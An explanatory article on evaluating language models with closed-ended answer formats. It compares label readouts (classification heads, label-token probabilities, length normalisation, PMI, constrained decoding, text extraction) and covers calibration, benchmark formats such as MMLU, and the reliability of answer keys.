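# Closed-ended answer formats for evaluating language models: label prediction versus open generation

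## What separates a closed-ended answer from open generation?

In a closed-ended format, a language model must choose its answer from a finite set that the tester fixed in advance, such as two class labels, the words "yes" and "no", or the letters A to D. In open generation, the model writes its answer freely. In *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) attribute the popularity of multiple choice to its simplicity and its similarity to human exams. They also argue that it does a poor job of testing writing and reflecting what people use language models for.

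### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are units produced by software called a tokenizer. Many tokens are whole words and others are fragments, so a tokenizer whose training text lacked the word "lower" can still represent it as "low" plus "er". A vocabulary usually contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to the 2025 draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing*.

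Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. In a later draft, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give an example with a vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

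Multiplying these next-token probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, its likelihood. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, which replaces the product with a sum:

log P(w₁ … wₙ) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

In the textbook's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all". The continuation "all the" therefore has a likelihood of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and a log-likelihood of about −1.08. Each further token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one, so long texts tend to score lower than short ones. This matters when a tester compares answers of different lengths.

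A language model writes by choosing a token, appending it to the text, and computing the probabilities again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always yields the same output. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature divides the scores before the softmax step, which controls how often less probable tokens are drawn. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95, which is nearly greedy. Greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so chat systems mostly sample, and the same model may give different answers to the same question.

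A base model has been trained only to predict the next token. It continues text, and a likely continuation may not be an answer. In their chapter on later training stages, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a GPT model was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on instructions paired with suitable responses.

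*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares two OpenAI models' responses to a short program and a question about the purpose of one of its lists. The base model, GPT-3, wrote four options lettered A to D and stopped, though it did answer the question in about half of its attempts. InstructGPT, which was trained on human demonstrations and preferences, wrote a two-sentence explanation that the paper describes as not quite correct. A base model may thus do fairly well on a test that needs only its token probabilities and fail one that requires a written reply, even though its knowledge of code is the same in both.

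### Closed and open formats

A closed-ended test allows a finite set of answers, called its label space, and label prediction is the task of assigning one of those labels to an input. Binary classification uses two labels. In SST-2, for example, sentences from movie reviews are labeled positive or negative. Multi-class classification uses more than two. Each item in MNLI pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the label records whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) made both datasets part of a larger benchmark.

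Yes/no questions look much like binary classification, except that each item poses its own question. An item in the dataset BoolQ, which Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reprint in *SuperGLUE*, supplies a passage about Barq's root beer and then the question whether the drink is a Pepsi product. (The passage mentions that Coca-Cola bottles it, so the answer is no.)

In multiple choice, even the options change from item to item. One is right and the others, called distractors, are wrong. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) quotes a chemistry item that asks "Which of the following is true for Br2 at standard temperature and pressure?" and offers four descriptions, of which the correct one is a red-brown volatile liquid. Unlike the label "positive", which means the same thing throughout SST-2, the letter B has no meaning outside its own question, so a model has to process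 the options as well as the question to use it.

Open formats range from a single word to a conversation. A short answer is a name, number or phrase. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on machine learning, points out that "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" are different strings, though both may answer the same question correctly. Correct explanations can differ in wording, organisation, examples and detail. For code, the model writes a program and the tester runs it against prepared checks. In dialogue, the model replies over several turns, and *MT-Bench* is a common example. In the version that *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes, a second model rates each reply from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance and coherence.

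Some open-ended answers are easy to grade. Raschka notes that exact numerical answers and executable code can have a clear score. Free prose is harder to grade because several responses can be valid, and one response can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, a summary may have its facts right but leave out the main limitation and use five bullet points when the user wanted three.

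### Membership in a set and separation from a list

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give the contrast a formal statement. Let Q be a question and R the model's response, which may be any finite text. Let A_Q be the set of all correct answers to Q. An open evaluation then has to settle whether

R ∈ A_Q

that is, whether the response belongs to the set of correct answers. If A_Q has a single member, comparing two strings is enough. In mathematics a correct expression can have infinitely many equivalent forms, but rules for symbolic equivalence often cope with them. In ordinary language nobody can list every acceptable paraphrase, and deciding membership becomes the hard part of the evaluation.

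Multiple choice avoids this problem. The tester picks one member *a* of A_Q, adds distractors w₁ … wₙ from outside A_Q, and shows the model the question with the whole list. Only *a* counts as correct, so a simple program can grade the response even if A_Q contains thousands of answers.

A closed-ended format changes the model's input as well as the grading. The model sees the correct answer among the options and has to distinguish it from the wrong ones. Chandak and colleagues call this a discriminative problem, whereas producing a correct answer from the question alone is a generative one. A model may also succeed by using patterns in the options that have little to do with the question. In their example from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, the model DeepSeek v3 picked the right option but gave a wrong answer when it saw only the question. This single example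 shows that a model can select a correct answer without being able to produce it, but not how often that happens.

The formalism applies only when someone can determine whether a response is true, which Chandak and colleagues acknowledge as an assumption. Arithmetic meets this condition, but a sample prompt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper, which requests a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal, does not. Stories can be better or worse, but there is no set of correct ones for R to belong to.

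Not every closed question has an open equivalent. Without the options, A_Q for the bromine item would include every true statement about bromine at room temperature. A tester would have to rewrite the item to ask it openly, perhaps as a question about colour and physical state. By contrast, listing the options adds almost nothing to a yes/no question, because its wording already implies both possible answers.

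### One question in four versions

One question from MMLU, the benchmark introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020), is simple enough to show in several formats: "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" The answer is 76, one more than 100 − 25, because the list includes both 25 and 100.

In yes/no form, the question might be "Does the list 25, 26, ..., 100 contain 76 numbers?" The model has to check a proposed value. Blind guessing succeeds half the time if the test has equal numbers of yes and no items. A model can also be marked right after miscounting. If the proposed value were 75, the right answer would be "no", and a model that had counted 80 numbers would give that answer too.

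The original version offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as options. A random guess is now right a quarter of the time, so a correct answer is somewhat better evidence. But a rough sense of size is enough to rule out 22 and 23, which are far too small for a list that runs from 25 to 100. The remaining choice between 75 and 76 does test the relevant point, since subtracting and forgetting to add one gives 75. The options can also alert a model to a mistake. A model that calculates 77 will not find it on the list and has a reason to reconsider.

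When the item is a short-answer question, the model must produce the number itself, with no options to hint at the answer's size or reveal a mistake. A_Q contains many strings that express the correct number, including "76", "seventy-six" and "There are 76 numbers in the list", and the grader has to accept them all.

The explanation version adds "and explain why" to the question. One good response subtracts 25 from 100 and adds one, while another starts with the numbers 1 to 100 and removes the 24 that come before 25. The model has to give a valid argument as well as the right number. It might reach 76 by bad reasoning, or describe the method correctly and then get the subtraction wrong. Someone has to decide how much credit these responses get, which isn't necessary when the answer is just the letter B.

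A model that can reliably explain the count will usually also pick 76 from a list, but picking 76 is weak evidence that a model can explain the count.

### From classifiers to models that write

Closed formats suited the models that first made them standard. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented an encoder, a model that turns each token into a vector using the words on both sides of it. People do not use encoders to write text. For a task with K labels, Devlin and colleagues added a classification head, a small layer that maps the model's internal state to K scores. If the state is a vector C of length H and the head is a K × H matrix W, the class probabilities are softmax(CWᵀ). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes how one pass through the network yields the probability of every class. Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on new data.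 Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights, up to 340 million of them, so each task needed its own full-size model. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT), which includes methods such as LoRA, avoids this by training only a small number of existing or added weights.

Devlin and colleagues reported much of their progress on GLUE, a benchmark of nine English tasks covering grammatical acceptability, sentiment, paraphrase, sentence similarity and several kinds of inference between sentences. Eight are classification tasks, seven with two classes and MNLI with three; the ninth, STS-B, requires a similarity score from 1 to 5. By July 2019 the best system averaged 88.4, above the estimated 87.1 for non-expert humans. SuperGLUE followed with eight harder tasks, including yes/no questions, a choice between two possible causes or effects, word senses, pronoun reference and reading comprehension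 with candidate answers. Its designers accepted only tasks with an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgment. This excluded some text generation tasks, so the difficulty of grading affected which abilities the benchmark covered.

MMLU shifted the closed format from testing sentence understanding to testing knowledge. Its 15,908 four-option questions cover 57 subjects, including law, medicine, history and mathematics. Students gathered them from free online sources, such as practice material for graduate and medical licensing exams. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because generated text was "notoriously difficult to evaluate" and had no standard metric, though they knew that some researchers saw it as the future of evaluation. Instead of fine-tuning the models, they put up to five solved examples in the prompt. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%, while the smaller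 ones stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) still calls MMLU a standard benchmark and analyses 4,272 models' answers to its questions.

Early users of OpenAI's trial interface used language models mainly to write. When Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort these customers' prompts, open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering together made up about 18%. Classification alone was 3.5%. The exact shares may not hold for other companies' users or for the present. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of public language tasks, FLAN and T0. On customers' prompts, their labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to the FLAN version's 78% of the time and to the T0 version's 79% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the public collections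 lean too heavily on tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering, and that their inputs are too uniform. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two.

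## How is a label read out of a language model?

A sentiment test may need one of two labels, but a language model outputs a probability for each of some 100,000 tokens. The procedure for turning this output into a label is called a readout. Some readouts require the model's weights, some require only its token probabilities, and the simplest requires only the text the model writes. Two readouts can give different labels for the same model and input.

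### A classification head

Devlin and colleagues added a classification head to BERT that scores each class from the model's internal state, rather than scoring words in the vocabulary. The head has one row of weights per class, so every output is a valid label.

To use a new classification head, a tester needs access to the model's internal state, which usually means having the weights. The tester also needs labeled examples, because the head's rows don't correspond to any class until they are trained. A head with 77 rows for 77 kinds of banking request no longer fits the task once the bank adds another kind. Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026), in *Koa-decision*, cite this inflexibility as a reason to classify with generative models. A head can also be added to a generative model, but training one is not equivalent to training the same model to write its answer.

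### Comparing the probabilities of label words

A generative model already has a layer that scores tokens, so the tester can read a label from it without any training. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) give GPT-3 two short reviews, each followed by "Sentiment:" and its label, and then a third review with the label missing. They take whichever of "Positive" and "Negative" is more probable as the next token as the prediction.

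For a prompt p and a label set C in which every label is one token, Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, write the softmax restricted to the label set as

P(c | p; C) = P(c | p) / Σ P(c′ | p), with the sum over all labels c′ in C.

If a model gives "Positive" a probability of 0.12 and "Negative" 0.04, restricting the calculation to these two labels yields probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 and ignores the 84% that the model gave to other tokens. A high restricted probability may therefore come from a model that was unlikely to write either label.

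Reading a label from next-token probabilities requires a probability for every label. Anyone with the weights can compute these, but a commercial interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may leave some labels without a score. The method also can't distinguish labels that begin with the same token, such as "very positive" and "very negative". A common remedy is to list the labels beside letters in the prompt and compare the probabilities of the letters. In multiple choice, this is called first-token scoring. The top-scoring letter is not always the one the model gives when it writes an answer.

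Dai and colleagues, most of whom work at Salesforce, instead add as many as 500 reserved tokens to the vocabulary and fine-tune the model to answer with exactly one of them. They repeatedly reshuffle which token stands for which class during training, so the model has to rely on the class descriptions in the prompt. It can then handle a new label set without retraining. On Salesforce's own task of routing customer requests, the method was 85.5% accurate and took about half a second per answer.

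Some label words start out more likely to be predicted than others. On DBPedia, a topic dataset with 14 equally common classes, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist". They attribute this partly to how common the words are in the training text, since a label name's frequency on the web correlated moderately (r = 0.67) with how often GPT-3 predicted it. GPT-3 also tended to repeat labels that appeared often or late in the prompt. Reordering four examples changed the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version on SST-2 from 54.3% to 93.4%.

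Their correction, contextual calibration, estimates this bias and divides it out. The tester replaces the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A", and records each label's probability. Each label's score on a real input is then

score(c) = P(c | prompt with the real input) / P(c | prompt with the content-free input).

With one two-example prompt, the model rated the input "N/A" 61.8% positive. If it rates a review 60% positive under the same prompt, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities gives corrected scores of 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for "Positive" and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for "Negative", so the label changes to "Negative". In the experiments, which averaged three content-free inputs, the correction raised the mean accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 points.

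However, "N/A" can carry content in some tasks. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a failure on QNLI, where the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match, so the model leans towards "entailment". Dividing the real predictions by the label probabilities from this input then adds a bias to them.

### Scoring whole label strings

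When labels run to several tokens, the tester can append each one to the prompt and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. For an input x and a label y with tokens t₁ … tₙ, the total log-likelihood is

s_TL(y) = Σ log P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), with the sum over all n tokens.

The predicted label is the one with the highest score, and a softmax over the scores gives a probability distribution over the label set. This method requires log-probabilities for text that the tester supplies, so an interface that reports probabilities only for text the model has generated is not enough.

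To offset the disadvantage of long labels, length normalisation divides the total by the number of tokens:

s_LN(y) = s_TL(y) / n.

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, also test a weaker length correction from Google's machine translation system, which divides by ((5 + n) / 6)^0.6, where n is the number of tokens in the label. For a two-token label, the divisor is about 1.10 instead of 2.

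Length is only one reason why a good answer can score badly. Another is that different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, and the readout counts only the one that the tester listed. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a question about what a man should use to submerge himself in water. The options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model that has not been shown these options may put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", so "puddle" may score highest. Holtzman and colleagues also report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first if the other option reads "U.S. of A."

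Their remedy resembles contextual calibration. It divides an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short, uninformative phrase from the same kind of task:

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | x_domain).

If the question is why a bar closed, x is "The bar closed because" and x_domain is just "because". A rare phrase such as "whirlpool bath" has a low probability after x_domain, which is the ratio's denominator, so it can score highest if x makes it much more likely. The logarithm of this ratio is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI).

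PMI scored best or tied for best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 test sets, depending on model size. With the largest GPT-3 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, accuracy was 33.2% with raw probability, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with PMI. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the natural continuation of a passage, accuracy was only 53.5% with PMI, compared with 77.2% with length normalisation. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that many wrong endings in HellaSwag are odd in themselves, so dividing by an ending's own probability discards evidence that it is wrong.

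Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing the items of COPA, a set of cause-and-effect questions. Instead of scoring "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", they scored "the bar closed" after each of the two causes, so that differences in wording between the scored texts could not favour either option. All the scoring methods then agreed, as they must when the scored text is the same, but Holtzman and colleagues took this as evidence that competition had been lowering the accuracy of raw probability. If so, that accuracy should have risen after the reversal, but it barely changed for the four GPT-3 models: from 68.4% to 68.4%, 75.8% to 76.8%, 79.2% to 79.0% and 85.2% to 83.6%. The evidence that PMI often helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps by correcting for competition.

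Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition from unlisted strings could change a model's answer. These strings share whatever probability the listed options leave over. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the two leading options, moving all of it to the runner-up would not change the winner. With "whirlpool bath" at 0.55 and "puddle" at 0.35, the remainder is 0.10 and the gap is 0.20, so competition could not have changed the answer.

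Showing the options in the prompt reduces the probability that a model gives to unlisted answers. For instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on each of three datasets. But showing the options lowered the accuracy of some base models, including OPT 30B, even though it raised the probability of the listed answers. In models that did benefit from seeing the options, PMI generally lowered accuracy, so it is mainly useful for cloze scoring, where the prompt doesn't show the options.

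### Constrained decoding over a tree of labels

The model can also generate the label while software restricts it to the allowed labels. The software first arranges the labels in a prefix tree. SST-5, a version of SST-2 with five grades of sentiment, has the labels "very negative", "negative", "neutral", "positive" and "very positive". If each word is one token, the tree has four branches at its root, for "very", "negative", "neutral" and "positive", and the "very" branch divides again. At every step, the software gives zero probability to any token that does not continue a branch. The tester therefore has to control how the model selects tokens, either by running the model or by using a provider that offers constrained output.

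Greedy constrained decoding takes the most probable allowed token at each step and never goes back. The probability tree, which Cook and Song include among their methods, uses the same tree to score all the labels. At each step it rescales the allowed tokens, or siblings, so that they add up to one, and it multiplies the results along each path:

The probability of a label y given an input x can be calculated one token at a time. At each step i, the model's probability for the label's next token tᵢ is divided by the total probability of all tokens c that could continue an allowed label from the same preceding tokens. Multiplying these ratios gives the label's probability: P(y | x) = product over i of [ P(tᵢ | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) / Σ P(c | x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ].

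These rules can give different labels, as in this invented example. Suppose a model reads a film review and gives "very" a probability of 0.45 as the first token, "positive" 0.30, "neutral" 0.10 and "negative" 0.05, with 0.10 left for tokens outside the tree. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.60, "negative" 0.35 and other tokens 0.05. The example ignores the end-of-answer token.

| Label | Total likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | Probability tree |
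|---|---|---|---|
| very positive | 0.270 | **0.520** | 0.316 |
| positive | **0.300** | 0.300 | **0.333** |
| very negative | 0.158 | 0.397 | 0.184 |
| neutral | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.111 |
| negative | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

Total likelihood multiplies 0.45 by 0.60 to give "very positive" a score of 0.27, below the 0.30 for "positive". Length normalisation averages the two log-probabilities, which is equivalent to taking the square root of 0.27, and the result of 0.52 is easily the highest score. It also ranks "very negative" above "positive", which is odd for a review that the model rates as probably favourable. Google's rule, which corrects less for length, gives 0.303 for "very positive" and 0.300 for "positive", so the longer label ranks slightly higher.

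In the probability tree, the four allowed first tokens add up to 0.90, so "positive" becomes 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.333 and "very" becomes 0.45 / 0.90 = 0.50. After "very", the allowed tokens add up to 0.95, so "positive" becomes 0.632 and the whole label "very positive" gets 0.50 × 0.632 = 0.316. "Positive" therefore ranks above "very positive". Greedy constrained decoding returns "very positive" because it picks "very", the most probable first token at 0.45, and then "positive", without comparing the two complete labels.

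Surface form competition could also change which label wins here. The five labels have a combined likelihood of about 0.88, which leaves about 0.12 for other strings, far more than the 0.03 gap between the top two labels.

Rescaling at every step also changes the labels' probabilities relative to one another. Dividing the total likelihoods by their sum gives 0.342 for "positive" and 0.308 for "very positive", a wider gap than in the probability tree. The gap is narrower in the tree because rescaling redistributes the 0.05 that went to other tokens after "very" between the two labels on that branch.

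Constraining a model to a list of labels as it generates can greatly change their probabilities. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose list includes "soccer gloves" and "used soccer shoes" but not "soccer shoes". Without the constraint, the model gives "soccer gloves" a probability of 0.06 and "used soccer shoes" 0.324. It starts with "soccer" 60% of the time and usually continues with "shoes". The constraint blocks "shoes" after "soccer", leaving only "gloves", so the probability of "soccer gloves" rises to 0.60, while that of "used soccer shoes" rises only to 0.36.

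Ye and colleagues prove that, for any amount of probability outside the allowed set, some combination of model and set produces a distortion that grows with that amount. This shows that bad cases exist but gives little information about typical ones. Scoring every permitted string in full avoids the distortion and is easy with five labels, but Ye and colleagues' lists have millions of entries, so they sample instead. Their algorithm draws a candidate by constrained decoding, then accepts it with a probability equal to the product of the shares of probability on allowed continuations at each step. It would accept a draw of "soccer gloves" only a tenth of the time, because "gloves" had a tenth of the probability after "soccer".

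### Free text and answer extraction

The last readout needs only the model's written reply, so it works with any chatbot. The prompt lists the labels and asks for one, and a program searches the reply for it. Cook and Song search for the longest labels first, because otherwise a search for "positive" would also match "very positive". They also try asking for the label in JSON, a standard format for structured data, and extract everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. A reply that the program cannot parse counts as wrong.

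Label extraction can fail even when the model's answer is correct. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) shows Llama3-8B working through a puzzle about dancers who swap partners. The model ends with the correct answer, "Helga!", but never gives the corresponding option letter, A. Its second step also wrongly pairs Bob with Lola instead of Sam. A program that maps "Helga" to A would mark the item correct without recording that mistake.

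A tester can also estimate confidence from text alone, either by asking the model for a percentage or a verbal rating, or by sampling it several times and counting how often the most common label appears. A hybrid method called P(True) shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is correct, and compares the token probabilities of "True" and "False".

### What the choice changes in practice

In November 2026, Cook and Song of the University of Sheffield compared all of these readouts except the trained head. They tested 11 open-weight Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, without giving them solved examples or letting them reason before answering. The five datasets were FEVER (fact-checking, 3 labels), SST-5 (5 labels), 20 Newsgroups (discussion topics, 20 labels), Banking77 (customer requests, 77 labels) and CLINC150 (requests to a virtual assistant, 151 labels,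 including one for requests that fit no other label).

They measured accuracy, discrimination and calibration. Accuracy is the share of correct labels. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so confidence assigned at random gives 0.5. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the mismatch, so lower is better. A model that is right 72% of the time and always reports 72% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

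The means below cover nine of the models. They leave out the two Llama 3.2 models, which were much less accurate than the rest.

| Readout | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 0.724 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Free text, 10 samples | 0.724 | 0.569 | 0.254 |
| Free text, then P(True) | 0.724 | 0.741 | 0.227 |
| JSON, then a percentage | 0.722 | 0.658 | 0.212 |
| JSON, then a verbal rating | 0.723 | 0.636 | 0.150 |
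| Constrained, greedy | 0.723 | 0.500 | 0.277 |
| Constrained, total likelihood | 0.723 | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Constrained, length-normalised | 0.723 | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Constrained, probability tree | 0.723 | 0.763 | 0.223 |
| Constrained, single-token labels | 0.667 | 0.758 | 0.256 |

(Plain free text and greedy decoding give no confidence score. Cook and Song treat them as 100% confident, which fixes their AUROC at 0.5.)

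For plain-text labels, the scoring rule made almost no difference to accuracy. Close calls like the invented review must be rare in these datasets, or the errors they cause cancel out. The quality of the confidence scores varied much more between readouts. Methods based on token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for asking the model for its confidence or sampling. Verbal ratings, from "not at all confident" to "completely confident", had the best average calibration but did poorly at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, probably because a five-point scale gives many answers the same score.

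Replacing the labels with single-token identifiers (letters) lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points on average, depending on the format. The drop varied widely between models. With constrained plain-text output, Llama 3.2 3B fell from about 49% to 34% and Gemma 4 E2B, the smallest Gemma, from 64% to 55%, but Gemma 4 31B lost less than a point. To use the letters, a model must keep track of a list of arbitrary codes, and the weaker models were worse at this. The identifiers still preserved discrimination, and they need only one decoding step.

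Cook and Song also propose decision-only scoring, which scores full labels with less computation. Many tokens in a prefix tree are forced. For example, if only one label in a set begins "comp.sys.mac", the rest of that label follows automatically. Decision-only scoring skips these tokens and counts only the positions where the tree branches. It cut decoding steps by 96% on Banking77, 92% on CLINC150 and 88% on 20 Newsgroups, though the reduction in time is smaller, and mean accuracy stayed at 0.723. It would change nothing in the invented example, because both steps there are real choices.

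Skipping forced tokens can also improve length normalisation. Forced tokens involve no choice, but those to which the model assigns a high probability still raise a label's average. For Gemma 4 E4B with constrained JSON output, accuracy was 50.8% when length normalisation included all tokens and 71.3% when it included only the tokens that involved a choice (decision-only normalisation).

The best open models matched Jev 1.13.0, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI that returns a probability for every label. Jev had an accuracy of 0.788 and an AUROC of 0.801. Gemma 4 31B was more accurate, at up to 0.803, and Qwen 3.5 9B had an equivalent AUROC of 0.802, but no single combination of model and readout beat Jev on both measures. Cook and Song used one English prompt per method and dataset, so their results don't show how much a different wording would change these numbers.

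### Does constrained decoding harm the answers?

Researchers disagree about whether forcing a model's output into a fixed format makes its answers worse. *Thinking Before Constraining* argues that it can, at least when the constraint also covers the reasoning. If a model must write its reasoning inside a JSON object, the mask that enforces the format removes any line of reasoning that breaks it, even if the reasoning is sound. The paper's alternative, In-Writing, lets the model reason freely and applies the constraint only after the model produces a trigger token, such as the one that ends a reply.

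On the grade-school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Llama3-8B scored 66.2% in free text, 48.9% under a full constraint and 77.9% with In-Writing. Gemma2-9B scored 82.7%, 84.2% and 86.9%. Both models scored highest with In-Writing, but the full constraint lowered only Llama's score. On a task of joining the last letters of several words, the full constraint again lowered Llama's score, from 41.9% to 28%, and raised Gemma's from 9.3% to 39%.

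The free-text scores are a poor baseline because Nguyen and colleagues looked for the answer after a set phrase such as "answer is:". On the multiple-choice puzzles about shuffled objects, Llama's free-text accuracy was 1%, far below random guessing. Much of the apparent gain from constraining the output on such tasks must come from making the answer easy to find.

A later paper by four of the same researchers defends the constraint. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, hold the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning fixed, and consider only the final answer. Let Y* be the correct answer, and let Zₜ be the share of probability that falls on allowed tokens at step t along its path. Masking and rescaling change the answer's probability to

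P_constrained(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

Each Zₜ is at most one, so dividing by it cannot lower the probability of the correct answer, as long as the constraint permits that answer. In the invented example, the probability of "very positive" rises from 0.27 to 0.27 / (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.316. Under the same condition, greedy decoding still produces any correct answer it would have produced without the constraint, because the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is also the most probable of the allowed tokens.

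Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on 11 open models are consistent with the proof. On the last-letter task, they passed identical reasoning to a second model that extracted the answer. Requiring an answer of exactly four letters raised accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1% for reasoning by Qwen3-1.7B and from 86.8% to 89.9% for Qwen3.5-9B. Rules that encode something about the answer, such as its length or range, gave gains of up to 17.4%, while rules that only enforced the format helped less. Constraining the reasoning was riskier. Forcing replies to open with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026, a set of competition problems, by 6.6%. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the differences blamed on the constraint in earlier studies mostly came from the prompts and formats.

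The proof does not guarantee that the right answer will be the most probable. In the soccer example, "used soccer shoes" rises from 0.324 to 0.36, but "soccer gloves" rises from 0.06 to 0.60 and overtakes it. The proof also treats the correct answer as a single string, whereas answer extraction accepts many. If a model tends to write "Answer:" and then the right label, text extraction would find that label. A constraint that blocks "Answer:" makes the model choose a label at a point where it had given every label token a low probability, and the most probable one may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues exclude this situation by requiring both conditions to use the same format, but it arises whenever a tester replaces text extraction with a label constraint.

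Cook and Song observed such openings in their free-text outputs, along with bullet points and markdown formatting, and counted how many items changed when they constrained the plain-text label. For Llama 3.2 1B on Banking77, the constraint turned 1.66% of all items from wrong to right and 11.59% from right to wrong. For Gemma 4 E2B on CLINC150, the figures were 0.31% and 2.78%. For Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 32B, neither figure exceeded 0.1% on any dataset. A plain-text constraint can thus harm small models most, even though they also produce the most unparsable replies, which it is meant to prevent.

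Constrained JSON produced larger changes in both directions. With Llama 3.2 1B, it changed 18.20% of CLINC150 items from wrong to right and 8.62% from right to wrong. On Banking77, it corrected 4.22% and spoiled 20.13%. Even among larger models, many answers could change with little net effect on accuracy. With Qwen3 14B on SST-5, the constraint corrected 7.47% of items and spoiled 8.91%, so about one item in six switched between right and wrong while accuracy fell by only 1.4 points.

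## Why does a fixed set of answers make evaluation easier?

Once a readout has produced a label, a program can grade it by comparing it with the answer key. This comparison takes almost no computation and gives the same result in every laboratory. Because the set of labels is finite, the tester can also calculate the score expected from guessing.

### An answer key instead of a grader

*Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) converted open questions about images from three datasets into multiple choice and scored both versions by fixed rules. The multiple-choice scores had correlations of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.97 with a language model's grades of the open answers, while the rule-based scores of the open answers had correlations of only 0.09, 0.19 and 0.00. The fixed rules were thus almost useless for comparing models unless the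 answers came from a list. The language model's grades are an imperfect reference, however, because they varied between versions of that model.

People still have to use judgment when they write the answer key. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, labeled about 10,000 prompts to the chatbot Vicuna as toxic or non-toxic. In a trial on 720 prompts, the four researchers who did the labeling agreed 96% of the time. To save work, they labeled 4,668 prompts based only on a low score from an automatic moderation tool. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, found clearer errors in Aegis 2.0, a collection of prompts that people had labeled safe or unsafe. Of its 1,964 test prompts, 219 also appeared in the training data, 34 of them with a different label. Removing the overlap left 1,709 test prompts.

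Faulty questions can shift scores in either direction. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that ten models did better on multiple-choice questions that had leaked onto the web or into training data than on sound ones, and worse on questions that broke two or more rules of good question writing. Laboratories that share a flawed test can therefore get comparable scores that are all wrong in the same direction.

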